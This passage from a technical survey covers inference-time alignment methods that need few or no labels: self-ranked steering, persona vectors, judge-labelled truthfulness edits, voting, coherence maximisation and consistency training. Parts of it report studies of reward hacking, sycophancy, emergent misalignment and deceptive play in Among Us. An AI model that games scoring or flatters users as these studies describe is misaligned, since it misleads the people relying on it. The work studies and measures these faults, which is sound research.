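If a ranker picked the worse answer 32% of the time at random, estimating a difference of means would take about eight times as many pairs as with a perfect ranker. The error rate should be lower when taking the best and worst of ten answers, since that study used questions the judge had answered poorly. But a model that has learned something false will probably both write the false answer and rank it first, and adding more pairs does not average out this error.

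### The claim of steady improvement

Zhu and colleagues state that each round improves the model's expected preference reward "under mild assumptions about oracle accuracy", where the oracle is the ranker. They don't spell out the assumptions or prove the result, and their scores don't rise in every round. Plain SIMS dropped from 20.06% to 19.98% between the third and fourth rounds, and SIMS-CS from 20.51% to 19.87% between the fourth and fifth. These small drops could be noise, but they fit a plateau better than continued improvement.

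Accuracy above one half would not guarantee improvement. Suppose a ranker scores each answer by its quality plus half of its confidence, where quality and confidence are independent and follow bell curves. The average gap between high- and low-ranked answers on each feature is then proportional to that feature's weight times its variance.

| Stage | Variance of quality | Variance of confidence | Contrast (quality, confidence) | Angle from pure quality | Pairs ranked correctly by quality |
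|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early round | 1 | 1 | (1, 0.5) | 27° | 85% |
| Later round | 0.25 | 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 63° | 75% |

The ranker hasn't changed, but once most answers are similarly good, its bias toward confidence contributes more to the contrast than quality does. It still ranks three quarters of the pairs correctly, but the steering mostly makes the model sound more confident. The reward can keep rising because the ranker also rewards confidence.

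PairRM can make errors of this kind. According to its model card, its choices matched the reference 84.6% of the time on a two-option test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They matched human judgements of chatbot conversations 59% of the time, compared with 34% for guessing and 64% for GPT-4. PairRM also processes at most 412 tokens of an answer, so anything after that doesn't affect its ranking.

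Self-ranking may be less stable. *CREAM* (2024) reports that in self-rewarding training, which updates a model's weights using its own rankings, small models began to get worse in the first round trained on those rankings. SIMS-PR showed no such early decline on llama3-8b, possibly because each round fits a new steering function to the original model, so mistakes don't build up in the weights. Mistakes can still carry over through the answers, since each round samples from a model steered using the previous rankings. An operator could detect this by having people compare a few answers from successive rounds, but that would reintroduce labels.

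## Samples graded by a second model: persona vectors and judge-made truth labels

In plain SIMS, a small reward model ranks the steered model's own answers. Other methods use a general-purpose language model as a judge, which either discards unsuitable answers or sorts them into good and bad. Its verdicts are labels too, so these methods are not label-free.

### How to build a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in research at Anthropic. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as playfulness or malice. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the procedure needs only a written description of the trait and can do the rest automatically:

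1. A strong language model reads the description and writes pairs of opposite system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), questions that should bring out the trait, and a scoring guide.
2. The model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait.
4. A program drops answers that don't match their prompt, such as a humourless answer to a prompt that asked for playfulness.
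5. The program averages the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer and takes the difference of means between the two groups.

The prompts determine the vector's sign, and the judge checks whether the model followed them. AlignEZ has no such judge, and about four in ten of its pairs were reversed.

Nobody uses people for this grading because there are too many answers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the recipe to 240 traits, with 2,400 answers for each side of each trait, or about 1.15 million answers in total. Having people grade them would cost about $770,000 at the price per human label given earlier.

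### How well the judge filters

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared the verdicts of their judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with people's. They built vectors for 385 traits in Qwen 2.5 7B, each running between two poles such as "joyful" and "miserable". They scored each answer by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, an answer scores 72 if the judge gives 80 a probability of 0.6 and 60 a probability of 0.4. They kept answers that scored below 30 or above 70, whichever matched the prompt.

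Four annotators then read 100 answers without seeing the prompts or the scores. They agreed with one another 76% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with them 73% of the time, so it did about as well as another person would. Among the answers the judge kept, the annotators saw the requested trait in 79%, no clear trait in 15% and the opposite trait in 6%. Without the filter, they would have seen the requested trait in about 63%, although the sample included extra answers that had gone against the requested trait.

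These errors are tolerable if they are random. If the unclear answers lie halfway between the two groups on average, the difference of means keeps 0.79 − 0.06 = 0.73 of its length. About 1.9 times as many samples make up for the loss, and the model can easily generate that many.

Geng and colleagues also compared the vectors with 77 million ratings of fictional characters by volunteers. If people tend to see two traits in the same characters, the vectors for those traits should be similar. Similarity between traits in the vectors had a correlation of 0.77 with similarity in the ratings. This is good evidence that the vectors capture what the trait words mean, though Geng and colleagues did not use them for steering. Stricter filtering, with cut-offs of 10 and 90, didn't improve the match. For 112 traits with enough extreme answers, it gave a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.86 for the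 usual cut-offs.

### Traits that the model refuses to show

A model trained to be harmless may refuse to write the harmful half of a contrast. When Geng and colleagues named only the trait in the prompt, 18 of 54 morally loaded traits had fewer than ten usable answers at the harmful end. When they told the model it was a fictional character known for the trait, all 54 had enough. But they chose the characters using the volunteers' ratings, so the procedure still relied on human judgements of individual characters.

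*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) has no such fix. Its judge discards refusals, but if fewer than five answers remain on either side, the procedure uses the unfiltered answers. This happened only for the trait "evil", so its vector may come mostly from refusals.

An invented example shows the danger. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for malice and the second for refusal. An ordinary answer is (0, 0), a malicious one (4, 0) and a refusal (0, 4). If 90% of the answers to the "evil" prompts are refusals and the rest are malicious, their mean is (0.4, 3.6), and its difference from the ordinary answers is 84 degrees away from the malice direction. Subtracting this vector to make the model less evil would mainly make it refuse less.

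### Steering with answers to aligned and malicious prompts

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a similar contrast but describe no filtering of the answers. Each answer is grouped only by its prompt, so the direction itself needs no labels. For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and a user asks about it. The two prompts for each scenario differ only in the closing instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

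Leaving out the filter probably did little harm, because the models followed these prompts well. On new scenarios, Llama 3.3 70B scored 93 out of 100 for honesty under the honest prompt and 24 under the dishonest one. GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, gave these scores and was also used to choose the layer and strength. Labels from a judge therefore entered at two of the five places.

Herbster and colleagues find the direction with a linear classifier, and on this model it nearly coincides with the difference of means. They then compare three ways of using it while the model follows a malicious prompt. The simplest adds the same vector to every token, as CAA does. The other two change a token only if its component ρ along the direction is below a threshold m, where the classifier is undecided. One sets ρ to a fixed target on the aligned side. The other, mirroring, uses

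ρ ← ρ + 2α(m − ρ).

If m is 0 and ρ is −0.5, a strength α of 1 moves ρ to 0.5, its mirror image. A strength of 4, which they used for honesty, moves ρ to 3.5.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with changes in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Condition | Honesty | MMLU change | Compassion | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned prompt, no steering | 93 | – | 81 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
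| Same vector added to every token | 75 | −13 | 78 | −7 |
| Fixed target | 77 | −16 | 75 | −4 |
| Mirroring | 62 | −3 | 71 | 0 |

Adding one vector, the usual way to apply a persona vector, recovered about three quarters of the lost honesty and nearly all of the lost compassion, but it considerably reduced general ability. Mirroring reduced general ability the least but also recovered the least. The fixed target did so much damage under honesty steering because it also moved the many neutral tokens that fell below the threshold. On Qwen3.6 27B, neither selective method lost more than about 2.5 points. The recovery scores are somewhat optimistic because Herbster and colleagues used them to choose the settings.

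Much of the effect on honesty came from steering the prompt tokens. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer, honesty reached 38 to 42 instead of 62 to 77. The vector, which was derived from a difference in instructions, may therefore work partly by weakening the malicious instruction.

Their other tests suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions. On MASK, a benchmark of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The honesty vector from the original model raised it to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with mirroring. Other misbehaviour was harder to correct. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with the fixed target and 20.8% with mirroring.

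A result from *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players, is harder to interpret. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from about 49% to 95% with the fixed target and to 80% with mirroring. Herbster and colleagues argue that the impostors became more honest rather than less capable. But the fixed target had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors may also have played worse. The mirroring result is more convincing evidence for their claim.

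### Truth labels from a judge

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on the judge. The model answers questions from TruthfulQA, and QwQ-32B, another language model, labels each answer as truthful or hallucinated. The steering vector is again a difference of means, so a wrong label puts an answer in the wrong average, whereas a mistake by a persona-vector judge usually keeps a weak example or discards a good one.

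Some properties, unlike truthfulness, can be measured without a judge. To shorten a model's reasoning, for example, Sun and colleagues compare its shortest 5% of answers with its longest 5%, which a program can select by counting tokens.

Their method then edits the model's weights instead of its activations, so it falls just outside inference-time alignment. For each attention head or neuron, it computes g, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and that component's average output. The size of the edit is

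λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a)),

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and a determines how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.4 and a = 0.5, a component with g = 0.3 gets an edit of 0.5, one with g = −0.3 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets none. The method uses only the vector's direction, so random labelling errors that merely shorten the vector would not change the edit.

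### What happens with a different judge

Sun and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having Claude Opus 4.6 label the same 408 answers with the same instructions.

| | Claude: truthful | Claude: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ: truthful | 222 | 55 |
| QwQ: hallucinated | 11 | 120 |

The judges agreed on 342 answers, or 83.8%. If each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 53%.

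The judges disagreed on 66 answers, and QwQ was the more lenient judge on 55 of them. If both judges made random mistakes at the same rate, the disagreements should split about evenly, and a split of 55 to 11 would be very unlikely. The judges probably differed in what they counted as truthful.

Sun and colleagues then rebuilt the vectors for Llama 3 8B Instruct from Claude's labels and repeated the edit. The last column shows average accuracy on GSM8K and two tests of programming knowledge and common sense.

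| Source of the labels | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40.3 | 74.7 | 65.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.1 | 68.5 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.6 | 73.2 | 66.3 |

Claude's labels gave 80% of the truthfulness gain that QwQ's did, without the loss of general ability. Sun and colleagues tuned the settings for QwQ's labels and reused them for Claude's, so retuning might narrow the truthfulness gap. They give no margin of error for the TruthfulQA scores, and the 2.5-point gap could be noise. The 6.2-point drop on GSM8K with QwQ's labels is much larger than the reported standard deviations of about one point.

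This supports the practical case for judge labels. The improvement didn't depend on one judge's opinions, and relabelling the whole set took only another run of the same prompt. Few researchers would have human annotators repeat the labelling just to check whether the result held.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between judges measures consistency, not correctness. Both judges may have picked up the same errors and preferences in training. Having people check the 66 disputed answers would show which judge was closer to the truth on those, but any shared mistakes would be among the 342 answers on which the judges agreed. People would have to check a sample of those too, as Geng and colleagues did for personality traits. Facts are harder to check than traits because annotators can believe the same myths.

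### Own samples or text from elsewhere

All these methods use the steered model's own answers, which should help for two reasons. Steering changes the model's activations while it writes, so activations from its own writing should be the most relevant. The same model also writes both the good and the bad answers. If a stronger model had written the good answers and a weaker one the bad, the vector would also include differences between the two models' styles.

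The evidence for steering is indirect, because none of the steering studies discussed so far varies who wrote the answers while keeping everything else the same. SIMS's labelled baseline used other models' answers, but it also used a different ranker. Herbster and colleagues credit much of their advantage over earlier honesty steering to better training data and the choice of layer. Their new steering rules can't explain most of the gain on MASK, because adding the vector to every token raised the unmodified Llama's score from 53.6% to 77.1%, compared with 81.2% for the best rule. But the data may be better because the scenarios are more specific, rather than because the model wrote the answers itself.

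The closest direct test concerns fine-tuning. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO, once on preference pairs made from its own answers and once on pairs made from aya-3B's. Training on its own answers improved the model in 10 of 14 settings. Training on aya-3B's answers improved it by at most 1.7 points, and the change was often close to zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the gap to who wrote the answers rather than their quality. Who wrote the answers may matter less for steering, because a steering vector keeps only an average difference, while DPO changes the weights to make particular answers more or less likely.

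To test this directly, researchers would collect answers to the same questions from two models and have one judge grade both sets. They would then run each set through the model to be steered, build a vector from each, and apply each vector at the same layer with its strength tuned separately. The two sets would need similar proportions of good and bad answers, since the better model would otherwise supply fewer bad examples.

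If a model answers a question with the same myth every time, the judge will find no truthful answer among its samples to contrast with the false ones. The vector then has to come from questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, or from text that someone else wrote.

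## Agreement among a model's own answers in place of labels

When a model answers the same question many times, its correct answers agree, while its mistakes often differ. Some methods therefore use agreement to decide which answers to trust, without a person, a reward model or a judge. The simplest, majority voting, picks the most common answer. Internal coherence maximisation looks for the set of labels that fits together best across many questions. Both can go wrong when the model's mistakes also agree.

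### Voting and reward-guided search

Best-of-N keeps the answer that a reward model scores highest, so a larger N makes it more likely to find an answer that the reward model overrates. If one answer in 500 is bad but outscores every good one, a batch of 10 answers has about a 2% chance of containing such an answer, and a batch of 1,000 has about an 86% chance.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, proposed QAlign to avoid this problem. It aims for the ideal compromise described at the start, with r for the reward and β for the price of departing from the original model. The method runs as follows:

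1. Have the model write an answer.
2. Pick a random point in the answer, discard everything after it and have the model write a new ending.
3. Replace the old answer with the new one with probability min{1, exp((r′ − r)/β) · L/L′}, where r and L are the old answer's reward and length, and r′ and L′ are the new one's. Otherwise keep the old answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then take the most common final answer in the resulting series.

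If β is 0.5 and the new answer is equally long but has a reward 0.5 lower, QAlign accepts it 37% of the time. With more steps, the series gets closer to a fixed target, whereas best-of-N moves towards more extreme rewards as N grows.

Majority voting picks the most common final answer among independent samples, without using a reward model. Weighted voting also uses independent samples, but weights each sample's answer in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is the sample's reward. The table shows accuracy with 1,024 samples per question from Tülu 3 8B before preference training.

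| Method | Reward model | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Yes | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority voting | No | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Weighted voting | Yes | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| QAlign | Yes | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |

Majority voting beat best-of-N by an average of 8.8 points without using any preference labels, and QAlign scored another 4.8 points higher. Faria and Smith report that QAlign scored 57% higher than a single answer, which implies that a single answer scored about 43%. Voting therefore achieved about four fifths of QAlign's gain. However, they sampled with a lot of randomness, which probably lowered the single-answer score and left more mistakes for voting to remove.

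A version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs averaged 65.6 with majority voting, slightly below QAlign, but it beat QAlign on three of the five tests. The preference labels therefore added 3.3 points to majority voting's average through DPO, or 4.8 through QAlign's reward model.

A reward model trained for one kind of problem can also do worse on another. In a separate experiment, Faria and Smith trained one on school mathematics problems with known answers. On GSM8K, best-of-N briefly did better than QAlign, then got worse as N grew. On a variant of GSM8K with changed numbers and irrelevant clauses, majority voting did better than best-of-N and weighted voting, and QAlign matched it only after a lot of computation.

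Voting suits short answers because they can match exactly, so two solutions that reach 42 by different routes count as two votes for 42. Open-ended texts, such as letters of apology, have no final answer to match, so each gets one vote. For such text, Faria and Smith instead choose the answer with the highest average similarity to the others, measured by shared words, and they used this method on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But the answer with the most typical wording is not necessarily the best one. If most letters contain the same empty phrases, the chosen letter probably will too.

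### How internal coherence maximisation finds labels

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) labels a set of statements as true or false without an answer key. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give each possible set of labels the score

U = α·P − I.

P measures mutual predictability. For each statement, a base model assigns a probability to its label, given all the other statements and their labels, and P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labelled true. Without this second term, labelling everything true could score highly, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

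Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4. The probabilities in the next table are invented, and α is 1.

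| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The first row scores highest. The second row reverses every label, which CCS can't detect. ICM can distinguish the two rows because the statements name the property, and the base model has learned from text what "harmless" means.

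Wen and colleagues set α between 20 and 50, which makes contradictions count for much less. At 50, the last row would score about −12 and the first about −21, so the wrong labels would win. For this reason, the search repairs contradictions as it goes instead of relying on the score to prevent them:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick a statement and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
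3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two statements and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount D, keep the change with probability exp(−D/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and falls towards 0.01.

The search accepts a drop of 2 about 82% of the time at a temperature of 10, but only 2% of the time at 0.5. It can also revisit statements it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with every initial label wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

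### Comparison with true labels and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on labels from different sources, then tested how accurately the models classified new examples. GSM8K and TruthfulQA have reference labels for whether an answer is correct. For Alpaca, a set of paired answers to users' requests, they used crowd workers' choices of the more helpful and harmless answer. The last column gives the accuracy of CCS probes on the same tasks.

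| Task | True labels (%) | Crowd labels (%) | GPT-4o labels (%) | ICM labels (%) | CCS probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

ICM came within about a point of true labels on two tasks and beat crowd labels by 2.5 points on the third. The crowd labels are a weaker standard because each training pair had only one annotator, while each test label was the majority choice of four. Individual annotators' mistakes therefore affected the training set more than the test set.

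The TruthfulQA result depends partly on labels, because the consistency rule used the answer key, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if the key marked both as true or both as false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The key marks all four as false, so a model that recognises one as wrong can label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, so this leak probably explains only part of the result.

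In another task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators averaged 60% on a sample of the test, while the model reached 79.7% with ICM's labels and 80.5% with true labels. ICM did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include that preference.

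Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes would do more harm than random ones when the labels are used to build a steering vector.

### Fine-tuning and prompting with ICM's labels

Fine-tuning on ICM's labels changes the weights, so it is not inference-time alignment. In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers and trained a reward model on them. They then used this reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with a reward model built from human labels. It did better on conversation and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from a different reward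 model, which Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus.

The reward models themselves differed more clearly. On a standard test, the one trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

The same labels can also go into a few-shot prompt, which shows the model labelled examples before a new question without changing its weights. Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depends on ICM's labels. Examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, compared with 68% for sixteen correctly labelled ones. Since random labels contain no information about the answers, most of that gain must come from showing the model what the task looks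 like.

Their bootstrapped few-shot method recovers most of the rest:

1. Have the base model label a batch of statements without examples.
2. Put eight of these statements in a prompt, four labelled true and four false, and have the model label a new batch.
3. Use 128 of the new predictions as examples in the final prompt.

When Shrivastava and colleagues also repaired contradictions between rounds, the method closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Their TruthfulQA result isn't label-free either, because they kept the consistency rule that leaks the answer key.

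Bootstrapping also takes much less compute. Each time ICM tests a change, it recomputes the probability of every existing label, so labelling n statements takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or more than 32,000 runs for 256 statements. ICM took hours to label that many with Llama 3.1 70B, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, although they confirmed their settings with its developers. On Alpaca, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 statements. Someone without an answer key would not have known when to stop the search. One of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings with separate code and a different model, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

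Both papers mostly used small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, true labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points. Label-free methods gained less, usually nothing, or collapsed to nearly random guessing. They did not test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a small set mostly brings out what the model already knows, while a large one also teaches it something new. The data also conveniently had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples. Bootstrapped prompting was less reliable on the harder data from Canavan and colleagues.

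A few-shot prompt of this kind classifies statements and doesn't itself steer what a model writes. But it could rank a base model's samples for best-of-N or SIMS, which otherwise need a reward model or a model that follows instructions well to do the ranking. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Shrivastava and colleagues tried this.

### Coherence as a regulariser

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why answers that fit together might also be more accurate. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole set. ICM's measure differs slightly because it uses the probability of each answer given all the others, instead of given those before it. Bootstrapping also approximately optimizes coherence.

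Their example concerns sauces for burgers and fries. Someone uses mayonnaise on both with probability 0.3. Otherwise, they use mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of these four combinations has probability 0.175. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, with probability 0.35, and the same is true of ketchup for fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, so it has the highest coherence.

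Coherence also measures how compactly the answers can be encoded using the model. If the encoding takes B bits, coherence is −B. For instance, a set of answers with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Preferring sets with a small B is a form of regularisation, which discourages a learner from memorising a few labels without finding the pattern behind them.

Suppose someone checks N randomly chosen answers against true labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on those answers differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

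√((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this is 32 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 100 bits. For one that takes 1,000 bits, it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

The bound depends on labels, since N is the number of labels. Coherence makes accuracy on the labelled questions a better guide to accuracy on the rest, but the bound doesn't show that a coherent set of answers is true when nobody has checked any of them. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the whole pipeline semi-supervised, since it combines some labels with unlabelled data. The search for coherence uses no labels, but they trace the missing supervision to the model's pretraining. They offer a conjecture, not a proof, about when the search alone would be enough.

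They also prove that, among codes of this kind, the one closest to the true source of the answers has the best worst-case guarantee, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest available. This is less reassuring for questions on which people often repeat the same myths, because a model trained on their writing may need very few bits to describe a coherent set of false answers.

### When agreement points to the wrong answer

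Majority voting can amplify a mistake that most samples share. For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and each sample is right with probability 0.6 on 70 of them and 0.4 on the other 30.

| Questions | One sample (%) | Vote of 11 samples (%) | Vote of 101 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 easier ones | 60 | 75 | 98 |
| 30 harder ones | 40 | 25 | 2 |
| All 100 | 54 | 60 | 69 |

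Voting raises overall accuracy from 54% to 69%, but almost eliminates correct answers to the harder questions. The amount of agreement doesn't distinguish these questions from the others, because the winning answer gets about 60% of the votes in both groups.

If there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win a large vote. If the model repeats one popular myth 35% of the time, the myth will usually win instead, and extra samples make this more certain. In Faria and Smith's results, TruthfulQA was the only test on which majority voting did worse than best-of-N. The gap was just 1.6 points, but TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and voting can't remove a mistake that is shared across samples.

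In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) measured how well agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness. They sampled 30 answers per question from each of 16 models. They then repeated the test with an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as one about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Their method, cross-contextual consistency, compares the answers with and without the added sentence. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

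| Benchmark | Agreement between repeated answers | Cross-contextual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |

Agreement was a good guide on four benchmarks and a poor one on the last two. This may be partly because those two are multiple-choice tests, where wrong answers agree more often because there are only a few options. Agreement can also overstate accuracy even when it ranks answers well. On SimpleQA, agreement differed from accuracy by 39 percentage points on average. Cross-contextual consistency reduced the gap to 17 points.

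Perfect agreement can also disappear when the context changes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. Agreement under one prompt, even on correct answers, is therefore weak evidence of how the model will answer when the context is misleading.

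Xu and colleagues also tested the model on questions related to each fact. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the facts whose related questions the model answered best, and by 28.8% for the facts whose related questions it answered worst. Accuracy on related questions predicts stability better than repeated sampling does, but measuring it requires labels for those questions.

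### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training uses agreement to change the model's weights. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what it does to models that already behave badly. They used seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, and seven methods:

| Method | How it works |
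|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token |
| Diverse decoding | Generates answers in three different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose |
| Multi-view consistency | Keeps answers that agree across different formats |
| Self-refinement | Has the model write a draft and then improve it |
| Self-rewarding | Has the model score its own answer and adds the score to the training text |
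| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | Trains the model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Trains the model to have the same activations with and without the cue |

Africa and Mani first fine-tuned each model to show one of four faults. One was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Another was emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice. The third was reliance on spurious correlations, in this case misleading clues in restaurant reviews. The fourth was sycophancy. They trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong ones.

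They then applied the consistency methods and measured the fault again. The next table shows the share of runs across all methods in which the fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points for ACT and BCT.

| Fault | Runs with a reduction (%) | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
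| Sycophancy | 25 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced the first two faults and usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. Earlier studies found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy, but those studies used ordinary models, whose answers without the cue were mostly not sycophantic. In this study, the answers the models learned to repeat were often already sycophantic.

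Africa and Mani also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes misalignment more common if the share of misaligned answers rises with the score, and less common if it falls. In the first case, having more candidates strengthens the increase. The result applies to best-of-N at inference as well as to training. In their experiments, however, the share of misaligned answers usually varied by less than 10 percentage points across the range of scores, so selection alone can't explain the large changes.

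As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned each model on one of its own answers to each prompt, with no selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy hardly changed, whereas self-refinement raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. They conclude that training on a model's own text does much to suppress the less stable faults, while selecting or refining answers strengthens sycophancy. But choosing answers with an outside reward model produced the same pattern, so the problem is not limited to methods that rely on a model's agreement with itself.

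The increase in sycophancy also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models but had almost no net effect on it in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani attribute this difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback. If they are right, the label-free step was safer in models that had already learned from preference labels.

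## Directions found without naming a behaviour

Most of the methods so far start from something a person wants, such as honesty. Researchers can also start from ordinary prompts, look for any direction that strongly affects a model or its answers, and find out afterwards what the direction does. This search needs no labels, but someone still has to recognise which directions are useful, and the names given to them can be wrong.

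### Searching for the largest change

Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a forum post, looks for vectors that change a model's later activations as much as possible. The search adds a vector θ of fixed length R at an early layer and, in its simplest form, adjusts θ to maximise

Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖².

Here Zₜ(θ) is the activation of token t at a later layer with steering, and Zₜ(0) is the same activation without it.

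Suppose the layers in between triple the first number of an activation and shrink the second to a tenth. Adding the vector (1, 0) then changes the later activation by 3, while adding (0, 1) changes it by only 0.1, so the search picks (1, 0). It could equally pick (−1, 0), because the formula doesn't specify which end of the direction is wanted. Random vectors rarely have such effects, because in thousands of dimensions they lie almost at right angles to any given direction. Mack found that random vectors of the same length as the useful ones mostly just reworded the model's answer.

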